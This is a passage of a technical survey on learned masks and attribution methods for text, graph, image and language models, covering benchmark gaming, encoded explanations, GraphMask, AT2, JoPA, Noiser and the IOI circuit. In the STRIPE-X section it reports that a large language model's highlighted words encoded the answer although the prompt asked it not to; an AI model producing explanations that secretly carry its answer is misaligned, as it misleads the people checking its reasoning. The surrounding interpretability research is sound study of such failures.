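Someone can change a model's behavior on masked inputs without changing its behavior on original ones. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this deliberately in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input is an original text, only the highlighted tokens, or only the remaining tokens. The wrapped model passes original texts to the normal model, assigns full confidence to the predicted label when given only the highlighted tokens, and assigns it zero confidence when given only the remaining tokens.

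If the model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 without changing the prediction or the highlighted words.

On a set of movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4%. Hsia and colleagues also add up the two scores, after reversing the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. The confidence on the original input cancels out, which leaves

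$$f(x_S)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\bar S})_{\hat y},$$

so the sum cannot exceed 1. Random highlighting scored −0.05 without the wrapper and 0.77 with it. The best real method without the wrapper, LIME, scored 0.37.

Few people would build such a detector into a model by accident, so the result does not make every published score worthless. But these scores cannot be used to compare the explanations of different models, because a higher score may come entirely from how a model treats masked inputs. Comparing several masks on one frozen model is safer, though a search can still exploit odd responses the model already has, as Fong and Vedaldi's optimizer did with its swirls on the cup.

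### Answers hidden in the pattern of the mask

A different problem arises when researchers jointly train the selector that chooses the masks and a new predictor that sees only the masked inputs, as in L2X. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) shows that the selector can then signal the label through the positions it keeps, regardless of the words in them. Suppose that reviews are either positive or negative and that training rewards short explanations. The selector, which receives the full text, can keep only the first word of every positive review and only the second word of every negative one. The predictor then learns that an unmasked first position means "positive". For "The acting is superb", the explanation would be "The". The predictions are accurate and the explanation is short, but the word "The" is no evidence that the review is positive.

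Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept, the best solution keeps at most one feature per example. When they tested L2X on handwritten digits, the new predictor recognized 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel each.

They propose detecting such codes with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on inputs with each feature removed at random half the time. Since these masks don't depend on the label, the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. Their own selector, REAL-X, uses a predictor trained the same way. INVASE, the other method in the table, resembles L2X but can vary the number of features it keeps.

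| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor, % | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

11.4% is close to guessing among ten digits. Retraining an evaluator on the selector's own masks, as the earlier method ROAR does, would not reveal the problem, because the new evaluator can learn the code too.

Joint training can also hide "switch" features, which only determine which other features matter. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. If the selector keeps the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, its choice reveals the troponin result, so the mask can leave that result out. On three artificial datasets with a switch feature, REAL-X always kept the switch, while INVASE kept it in 38% to 47% of cases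 and L2X in 24% to 62%.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) trace part of this to fixed replacement values. Suppose a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C, and removing the temperature from the input replaces it with 0. The selector can remove the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that exactly 0 means warm. If warm and cold days are equally common, the explanation omits the deciding feature half the time with no loss of accuracy. In their experiments with an even split, INVASE identified the deciding feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, compared with 100% for REAL-X and their own method.

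Hide&Seek replaces each removed feature with a random value of the same feature from the data. If a warm day's temperature is removed, for example, its replacement can be any temperature in the data, so no single value can serve as a signal. This fully prevents such signals only if the random values also fit the remaining features, which is hard to achieve, so Hide&Seek draws each value independently. A predictor could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations, though the experiments found no sign of this. Hide&Seek trains in 5 seconds on a task that takes REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes, but its selections can still be poor. In one test with highly correlated credit data, it found 67% of the relevant features and 26% of its choices were wrong, while INVASE made no mistakes.

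EVAL-X is an imperfect detector of encoded explanations. Hsia and colleagues built explanations from the predicted label alone, choosing the ten words in each review that are most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on these words, against 92.5% for the full model. This is within the 10% drop they allow before calling an explanation encoded, so the explanations passed. Typical words such as "superb" can be real evidence for "positive", but this method uses no information about how the model reached its prediction. If the model called a mostly negative review positive, the method would still pick out the few positive words.

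Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem more exactly. An explanation encodes if the choice of features helps to predict the label even for someone who already has their values. In symbols, for at least some inputs,

$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the mask kept } S) \neq P(y \mid x_S).$$

In the example with two kinds of review, when the first word is "The", the chance of a positive review is near 50%. Knowing that the mask kept the first word raises that chance to 100%. Puli and colleagues prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR always ranks explanations that don't encode the answer above those that do, and they offer a score, STRIPE-X, that does. The final version of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* applies STRIPE-X to a large language model asked to highlight words in movie reviews. The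 highlighted words encoded the answer even though the prompt asked the model to avoid this.

### Which problems remain with a frozen model

The proofs about joint training do not apply to DiffMask because they require a predictor that learns what each mask pattern means. DiffMask freezes the model it studies and learns only the gates and the replacement vector $b$, so a frozen BERT cannot learn that an open first position means "positive". However, the frozen model has to respond to unfamiliar masked inputs, whereas a new predictor becomes familiar with them during training. Jethani and colleagues raise this out-of-distribution problem against methods that reuse the original model.

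Masks can still encode the model's answer in a limited way through $b$. The model gives some default answer when the whole input is replaced with $b$, and the masks for that answer can be nearly empty, as with the brain-scan classifier that shifts toward "healthy". If the default is "positive", an empty mask encodes "positive", while the words kept for negative reviews are real evidence. Sharing $b$ across the dataset does not prevent this, because the same default works for all the positive reviews.

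Switches can disappear as well. If a frozen model receives 30°C whenever the temperature is missing, removing the temperature doesn't change its output on a warm day. Even a mask predictor that reads one position at a time can learn this, because it needs only the temperature. Drawing replacements at random, as Hide&Seek does, would help here too.

EVAL-X is less useful for a frozen model because it measures whether the kept words predict the label, not whether the model used them. A simpler check is to train a small classifier to predict the model's answer from the pattern of open and closed gates, without the words. If the classifier does much better than chance, the pattern may encode the answer. But it could also do well because negative reviews are longer, so the next step is to compare reviews of similar length.

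| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average score is unchanged but many predictions differ | Training limits only the average divergence | Count matching predictions and check the divergence of each example |
| Random masks of the same size work as well | The model needs little of its input, or the optimizer is weak | Compare with the best of many random masks at equal cost |
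| Scores vary between seeds | Several sufficient subsets, or unfinished training | List the tokens that vary and remove them together |
| Masks look the same for a model trained on shuffled labels | The method responds to the words more than to the model | Plant a rare word unrelated to the label and see whether the masks keep it |
| Results change with the replacement | Masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model | Repeat with a second replacement or with fluent rewrites |
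| Masks are nearly empty for one class | The replacement vector supplies that answer | Run the model on a fully replaced input |
| A jointly trained predictor is accurate but the kept words look irrelevant | The mask pattern encodes the answer | Predict the answer from the pattern alone, or use STRIPE-X |
| A deciding feature is missing from about half the masks | The fixed replacement falls on one side of a switch | Draw replacement values from other inputs |
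| The mask keeps one of several relevant tokens | Hindsight bias | Change the dropped tokens instead of removing them |

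## Applying learned masks to graphs, images and large language models

A learned gate can go on any vector that a network passes forward, so the method isn't limited to words or to BERT. It needed only modest changes to work on graph networks and image models. Applying it to large language models is harder, and most recent attribution methods for them don't train gates.

### Edges in a graph network

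A graph neural network computes a message for each edge in each layer from the vectors of the two nodes and the type of edge. Each node then combines the messages it receives, usually by taking their sum, average or maximum. GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, gates every message in every layer. As in DiffMask, a closed gate replaces the original with a learned vector, with a separate vector for each layer. Replacing messages keeps the number that each node receives the same. If a node averaged four messages and two were deleted, each of the others would count twice as much, and a network trained on nodes with many neighbors might become unstable.

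GraphMask also masks all layers together, whereas DiffMask masks the hidden states of only one layer at a time. GraphMask's predictor sets every gate from an ordinary run of the model. A second run applies the gates from the bottom layer up, so each layer receives node vectors computed without the messages dropped in lower layers. The edges that GraphMask keeps are therefore sufficient as a set, and a reader can follow paths from node to node through the layers.

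Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied this to a question-answering model on WikiHop, where the evidence for an answer may be spread over several documents. The model has three layers, and each node in its graph is a mention of an entity. The masks kept 27% of the edges and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. The table shows where the kept edges were, as percentages of all kept edges.

| What the edge connects | Share of all edges | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
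| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions with the same text | 8.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Mentions in the same document | 13.2 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Mentions linked by coreference | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other pair | 73.5 | 31.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |

The bottom row shows how the surviving edges are divided among the layers, so it adds up to 100. The 51.6% is the bottom layer's share of all surviving edges, not the fraction of its own edges that survived. The catch-all edges between unrelated mentions make up almost three quarters of the graph but less than a third of the surviving edges, and they survive only in the bottom layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model uses them there to pool context. Edges between matching mentions or within a document survive in every layer.

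Coreference edges link different expressions for the same thing, such as "she" and "Marie Curie". The model's designers had found that removing these edges made little difference, but the mask kept some. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it kept joined mentions with matching text, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset. The model seems to use coreference to link mentions whose text doesn't match, which is easy to miss in an average over all questions.

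The masks also show evidence spreading out from the query. The share of surviving edges that lie on a path from a query entity rises from 11.8% in the bottom layer to 42.7% and then 73.8% in the layers above. These paths reached the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and the average candidate almost as often, in 69.2%, so the network apparently collects evidence about all the candidates, including those it rejects.

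WikiHop also provides a test of amortization on a real task. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted the gates to each example separately, 91.0% of the surviving edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. But dropping the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. This is good evidence that the separate masks misrepresent the model, although part of the 26% drop may occur because the two later layers receive unfamiliar vectors. The shared predictor was also fairly stable, as its gates had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 across five random seeds, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

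### Syntax edges for semantic roles

The second application was semantic role labeling, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. The graph is the sentence's syntax tree. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied a graph network alone and one on top of an LSTM. With the LSTM, the masks kept 4% of the messages and F1 changed by −0.62%. Without it, they kept 16% and F1 changed by −0.79%. The model with the LSTM may need fewer messages because the LSTM already carries information between nearby words.

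For verbs, the most important surviving edges were those to subjects and objects, and for nouns, those to modifiers. The masks kept 98% to 99% of the edges that directly connected a predicate to one of its roles. Several relations that occur in more than a tenth of the sentences, including coordination and parts of names, were entirely unnecessary.

This graph network has its own gates, which scale each message by a number between 0 and 1. They are a poor explanation of the model's decisions because they mostly adjust the size of messages, and a low value doesn't mean that the model can do without the message. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped all messages whose built-in gate was more than one standard deviation below the mean, they removed 42% of the edges and F1 fell by 16.1%. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the edges and lowered F1 by less than 1%.

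### Patches in a vision transformer

*Vision DiffMask* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) puts the gates on the patches of a vision transformer. It trains one predictor on a whole dataset, whereas CoIBA fits a new mask to each image. The predictor consists of 14 small networks. Two take the patch's embedding as input, one before and one after the model adds position information, and the other 12 take the hidden states of the model's layers. As in DiffMask, the final gate is the product of the gate values from all the networks.

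Multiplying a patch by zero would turn it black, and a vision transformer processes a black patch as part of the picture. Nalmpantis and colleagues therefore replace masked patches with a single vector learned for the whole dataset. They also set a stricter KL limit of 0.1 and begin with about 30% of the patches masked, while DiffMask begins with almost none. For ImageNet, they start training from the gates trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

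Nalmpantis and colleagues tested faithfulness with a grid of nine patches. Some patches were red and the rest were in six other colors, and the model counted the red ones with 100% accuracy. They expected a faithful mask to keep either all the red patches or all the others, since either set determines the count. In their sample maps, Vision DiffMask always did this, while Grad-CAM and two attention-based methods sometimes failed.

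This test is easier than counting digits. If the model treats the replacement as "not red", removing any red patch changes the answer, so the smallest sufficient subset is all the red patches. Exact erasure would find the same set, so the test cannot reveal hindsight bias. Which patches the mask keeps, red or the others, may also depend on whether the model treats the replacement as red, so the choice is little evidence of how the model counts.

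On CIFAR-10 they removed patches in order of their scores and measured the area under the resulting curves.

| Measure | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, most important first (higher is better) | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| KL, least important first (lower is better) | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Accuracy, most important first (lower is better) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
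| Accuracy, least important first (higher is better) | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |

Vision DiffMask is best when the least important patches are removed first, which is close to what it trains for. It does worse when the most important are removed first, because its scores are nearly all 0 or 1. If it keeps a whole airplane, it doesn't rank the airplane's parts, so the first patches removed are almost arbitrary. Attention rollout ranks the fins highest, and losing them probably hurts the model more. The paper's text gives the two removal orders the other way round, but only the reading used here fits whether the paper counts higher or lower values of each score as better.

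The ImageNet results are sample maps without scores. The masks cover all the prominent objects in a picture, as expected from a method that preserves the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one. The maps look sensible, but this is evidence only that they are plausible. Nalmpantis and colleagues report that the masks sometimes drop smooth parts of the main object and keep a secondary object, such as the rider on a horse.

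### What gets harder with large language models

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) lists three difficulties with explaining answers based on a supplied text: running the model takes a lot of compute, the input is long, and the output is text rather than a label. Training gates also requires memory for gradients, and most of these models have no token that represents missing input.

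When the output is text, the usual approach is to keep the original response $y$ fixed and measure how probable it is after masking:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Small changes in token probability compound over a long response. If masking lowers the probability of each token by 1%, a 200-token response keeps only 13% of its original probability. The response also contains information about the prompt. Once it includes "Austin", the model can predict later mentions of Austin without the question, so a mask for a later sentence may drop the prompt words that determined the whole answer.

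Computing gradients takes memory because the backward pass uses values from every layer of the forward pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, storing one such vector per token and layer at two bytes per number takes 2.6 gigabytes, and the backward pass needs several vectors of at least this size for each token and layer. They can be recomputed instead of stored, but that makes every training step slower.

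To get around the missing "absent" token, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything that could have stood in a token's place. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)\; P(t \mid \text{the rest of } p)},$$

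where $t$ runs over the whole vocabulary. They use the model's own next-token probabilities to calculate how likely each $t$ is in that position. This gives "removing a token" a clear meaning without any artificial input. But computed in full, the sum needs a run for every token in the vocabulary, and the method learns neither a gate nor a predictor. It also removes one position at a time, so it can miss duplicate evidence.

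### Learning from attention and ablations

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a predictor without sending any gradients through the language model. Their method, AT2, starts from the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Some attention heads follow the information that the model uses and others don't, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

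$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so AT2 has only 1,024 numbers to learn.

The training signal comes from removing parts of the input (ablation). For each example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove each source with probability 1/2, run the model and record the probability of the original response, repeating this 32 times. The predicted effect of each ablation is the sum of the remaining sources' scores, and training adjusts $\theta$ so that these predictions correlate with the measured probabilities. To remove a source, they block attention to it in every layer and head, so they need no replacement vector.

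Removing random halves of the input handles duplicate evidence better than leave-one-out. Suppose again that the output is 1 if "superb" or "brilliant" is present and 0 otherwise. The output is always 1 when "superb" is present, and when it is removed, the output is 1 only if "brilliant" remains, which happens half the time. A linear model fitted to these results gives each word a score of 0.5, while leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. AT2 approximates such scores from attention. It does not penalize the number of sources, so nothing pushes it toward a single sufficient word.

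Training AT2 on 2,000 examples takes 64,000 runs of the model. The main alternative fits a separate linear model to each example and needs at least 32 runs for each one to perform about as well, so AT2 uses less compute overall once it has explained more than about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 explains a response in less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself.

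In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 gives high scores to tokens related to the answer, while the plain average over all heads gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to discard less important passages before asking a model the question again. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires two of the several passages provided, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with 32 ablations per question.

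Improved answers are useful evidence because they don't depend on AT2's scores matching the effects of further ablations. The other tests do, and their ablations remove sources in the same way as the ones used to train AT2. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that blocked attention can itself be unfamiliar to a model, so AT2 may predict ablation effects accurately even where those effects partly reflect the model's reaction to missing text.

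### Searching for a few decisive tokens

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, look for the tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original response. JoPA stands for joint prompt attribution. For a chosen number $k$, it solves

$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^T} \; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid m \odot x) \quad \text{with exactly } k \text{ zeros in } m,$$

where $T$ is the length of the prompt and $m \odot x$ multiplies the removed tokens by zero. This resembles Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game. It asks which tokens the response needs, not which tokens are enough for it. In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing either "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little because the model can infer one from the other, so the method has to test them together.

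The first version of the paper, *XPrompt* (2024), describes the search:

1. Compute one gradient with respect to the mask while every token is present.
2. Remove the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one removed token and one remaining token at random, favoring large gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less probable, and repeat from step 3.

Chang and colleagues' search learns neither a gate nor a predictor. They considered a continuous mask but rejected it because gradient descent needs many backward passes and rounding the result to 0 or 1 can introduce large errors. They didn't compare their search with a trained mask. Hard Concrete gates largely address the rounding problem, but training them still takes many backward passes.

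The table shows the ratio of the response's probability after removing three tokens to its original probability, for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Lower is better.

| Method | Instructions | News | Counseling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.602 | 0.910 | 0.760 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.726 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Joint search | 0.549 | 0.604 | 0.710 |

The joint search optimizes this probability, so some advantage is unsurprising. The large gap on news still suggests that removing tokens jointly finds dependencies that removing them one at a time misses. A more independent measure is the similarity in meaning between a newly generated response and the original. On news, this similarity was 0.841 for the joint search and 0.866 for integrated gradients, a much smaller difference.

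The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,170 to 1,807 seconds for leave-one-out. Chang and colleagues say leave-one-out was slow because the software processes the response one token at a time, so a more efficient implementation would probably narrow the gap.

### Small noise instead of removal

Removing a token completely can produce a strange input, so *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds a small amount of random noise to the token's embedding instead. For each token separately, it uses binary search to find the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts, $k_{\min}$, to each token in turn and scores the token by the resulting drop in the prediction's probability.

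Noiser learns neither a gate nor a predictor, and it needs no gradients. With 10 search steps per token, a 50-token prompt takes about 500 runs to find $k_{\min}$ and 50 more for the scores, before any averaging over different noise. Longer prompts need more runs, and each run is slower, so the method is poorly suited to long documents.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their faithfulness score combines softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It uses the logarithm of the ratio to a random baseline, so a score of 0 means no better than random.

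| Task | Noiser | Best of nine other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing facts | 1.81 | 0.59 (input times gradient) |
| Linking distant words | 5.07 | 3.01 (leave-one-out) |
| Continuing biographies | 5.58 | 3.67 (leave-one-out) |

The Noiser paper also tested whether a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, could guess the original output from the highest-ranked half of the words. It succeeded for 51% of the prompts with words chosen by leave-one-out and 45% with words chosen by Noiser, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that Noiser has the best success rate. But the test depends on what a different model can infer from the words, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

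$k_{\min}$ is also less clearly the best choice than the paper suggests. Scaling the noise by its expected length instead gave an average score of 1.72 on the factual task, close to the 1.81 for $k_{\min}$, and did better on both Gemma models. The more basic limitation is that a slightly noisy token keeps most of its information, like a token whose gate is at 0.9. A low score for a token shows that disturbing it slightly has little effect on the prediction, but removing the word might still change the prediction.

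### Methods that need one backward pass

Some recent methods replace repeated runs with a single backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* measures how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect a chosen aspect of the output, such as one word's score or the model's confidence. Two of its three variants significantly outperformed older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces the target word's output vector back through the frozen model.

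Jantsch and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing token embeddings with zeros. On SQuAD, their method scored 92.5 when only the top tokens were kept, compared with 89.5 for the model's average attention from the last position. Plain attention did slightly better when the top tokens were removed. On movie reviews, their method had a much larger lead. Both methods take one pass, and neither trains a gate or a predictor. Attention scores that take little compute can therefore be good on one task and poor on another, which supports AT2's approach of checking them against ablations.

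### How much work trains gates on prompts

Very little work published in 2025 and 2026 seems to train gates on the inputs of large language models. Literature searches found a few related methods for text, but none that trains gates on retrieved passages or reasoning steps.

The closest recent method is *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), which trains an explainer network to produce a separate mask for each class of a frozen text classifier. Like DiffMask, it is amortized, but its continuous mask values can leak information, and replacing tokens with a zero vector can give the classifier unfamiliar inputs. It also explains classifications, not generated text. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes Attributive Masking Learning, which trains a model to find influential tokens by masking a language model's input. The survey notes that the method's inventors proposed five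 ways to replace tokens but implemented only one. Arora and colleagues do train masks at this scale, but on the model's internal parts.

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) marks each retrieved document with an identifier token and attributes the answer using the scores the model gives these tokens as it writes. This requires fine-tuning the model, so it doesn't explain the original one. Gates may be unnecessary for retrieved passages, because with ten passages one can test every combination when the answer is important. They would be more useful for hundreds of sentences. They could use AT2's kind of removal by multiplying each sentence's attention weights by its gate before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A closed gate would then block the sentence in every layer without a replacement vector.

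Two papers select reasoning steps without gates. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) removes steps that contribute little to a correct answer and uses the shortened reasoning as examples for a model to imitate. It aims to make reasoning more efficient, not to explain how the model reached a particular answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looks for a core set of steps that is enough for the model to reach its answer, in chains of up to 8,000 tokens.

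Before searching, it removes steps that could by themselves act as shortcuts to the final answer. A gate trained on reasoning steps would need a similar precaution. If one step reads "so the total is 42", the L0 penalty favors keeping that step and dropping the calculation that produced it.

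## How masks over tokens and states differ from circuits of components

Arora and colleagues use masks to select components rather than words. A component is a part of a network, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions, or an MLP block, which processes each position separately. A circuit is a subset of the components and their connections that carries out one behavior across many inputs. Circuit searches can use the same gates and gradient descent as DiffMask, but their results mean something different.

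### Four differences

| | Token or state mask | Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the gates control | a token or hidden state at one position | a head, MLP block, neuron or connection |
| Range | one input | all the inputs of a task |
| Usual replacement | a neutral or learned vector | the component's average, or its value on a contrasting input |
| Claim | the output needed this information | these parts did the work |

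A hidden state is the sum of everything the layers so far have added at one position, so closing its gate removes the contributions of many components at once. Closing a head's gate removes only what that head adds, usually at every position. Readers therefore can't tell from an open state gate which head supplied the information, or from an open head gate which word the head attended to.

DiffMask trains its predictor on a dataset but outputs a new mask for every sentence, whereas a circuit search fits one mask to the average over a task. A head that matters in one sentence out of fifty adds little to that average, so the search can leave it out of the circuit even if the head determined the model's output for that sentence.

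The choice of replacement affects the result most. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit searches, replaces each removed component's value with its value on a contrasting input, as in activation patching. The paper cites the argument that this gives a component only values it would actually produce, while noise or constants may not. The combination of values from two inputs may still be new to the model. A contrasting input also removes only the information that differs between the two inputs, whereas a neutral vector removes all the information in the component. Mueller and colleagues point out that the contrast therefore largely defines the task. If the contrasting input replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains how the model picks the right name over a random name, but not how it produces a name at all.

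### One sentence explained both ways

The best-known circuit explains how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

The token and state masks described here for this sentence are illustrations, not published results. A search for the smallest sufficient subset might keep "Mary", "gave" and the final "to" and replace both occurrences of "John". With "Mary" as the only name left, the model would very likely still predict it. Dropping "John" would then be an example of hindsight bias, like dropping the 1s in the digit-counting task. A shared predictor that reads one word at a time would probably keep all three names, since a name alone doesn't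 show who receives the drink.

The published circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The table compares the circuit with a plausible state mask. It numbers layers from 0, as Wang and colleagues do.

| Position | What the circuit's heads do | Illustrative state gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the name from here | open until layer 10 has read it |
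| first "John" | heads at later positions read the name and its position | open in early layers |
| "went" | a head stores here that the previous word was "John" | open in early layers, once that copy exists |
| second "John" | heads record that the name has occurred before, and where | open until layer 8 has read it |
| "gave" | nothing | open in early layers |
| final "to" | heads in layers 7 and 8 write which name to avoid, then name movers write "Mary" | open to the end |

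The row for "gave" differs because the two methods use different replacements. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. Those sentences also contain "gave", so the average preserves the information that a recipient comes next, and the circuit doesn't need a head to supply it. DiffMask's learned vector would remove that information. The circuit thus explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", while the masks would also have to account for why it predicts a name.

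The circuit shows much more specifically what information moves, whereas the state mask would show only that the prediction depends on something at the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that the heads there mainly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name, which steers the name movers' attention away from that position. They tested this by altering the two signals separately. Giving these heads' outputs the wrong position lowered the model's preference for "Mary" almost as much as disrupting the heads in layers 7 and 8 that read them. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

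To find the heads, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching. This method replaces what one head sends directly to another part of the model with its value from a sentence with different names, and leaves the other heads' direct contributions unchanged. Three name movers affected the answer most directly. The researchers then looked for the heads that steer the name movers' attention, and then for the heads that provide input to those heads.

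### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues measured success by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. With only the 26 heads active, it averaged 3.10, or 87% of the original, which makes the right name about 22 times as likely.

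The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, because each head counts at only one position. The test also left every MLP block in place, and the model can't do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. The circuit is therefore a small part of the model's attention and doesn't work by itself.

Circuits also have a problem like the one with "superb" and "brilliant". When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over. Removing heads one at a time can therefore underestimate their importance, and a circuit can reproduce the output while leaving out parts that the model uses.

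Wang and colleagues tested for such omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike. They did when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but a targeted search found sets whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and two heads that lower the right name's logit. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but its incompleteness was easier to show. As with token masks, matching the output doesn't show which explanation is better.

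The circuit did suggest a new way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 avoids repeated names, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

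### Masks over neurons

Some methods combine features of both approaches. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) gated single neurons in a 1,300-neuron LSTM language model. They used DiffMask's Hard Concrete gates and learned replacement values but reversed the goal, looking for a few neurons whose replacement flips the model's prediction.

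The replacement works as in DiffMask, except that a mask value of 1 marks a neuron to replace. Training lowers the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{the word the model preferred})}{p(\text{the alternative})}$$

while a multiplier limits the number of replaced neurons. The intervention succeeds when the ratio falls below 1. One task was to switch a verb between singular and plural, and another was to switch the pronoun for a person in some profession between "he" and "she". A further penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions. The same mask and values apply to every sentence, as in a circuit, but the simplest version intervenes only at the sentence's subject, as a state mask could.

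| Intervention | Task | Neurons replaced | Predictions flipped, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the subject only | verb number | 5.0 | 88.8 |
| At the subject only | pronoun | 5.7 | 95.8 |
| At every word | verb number | 3.3 | 99.3 |
| At every word | pronoun | 3.3 | 100 |

Intervening at every word works better but disturbs the other predictions more. For verb number, the KL divergence from the original predictions rises from 0.032 to 0.075. The results were stable over five retrained language models, where intervening on an average of 4.7 neurons flipped 88.7% of verbs.

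The method also recovered two neurons that earlier researchers had found by testing neurons one at a time. One appeared in all 25 runs and the other in 44% of them. Two neurons that the earlier search had missed also appeared in every run. Gates were again easier to train than REINFORCE. Under the same limit on neurons, gates flipped 92.3% of verbs using 4.3 neurons after half an hour of training, while REINFORCE flipped 87.6% using 6.0 neurons after 3.6 hours.

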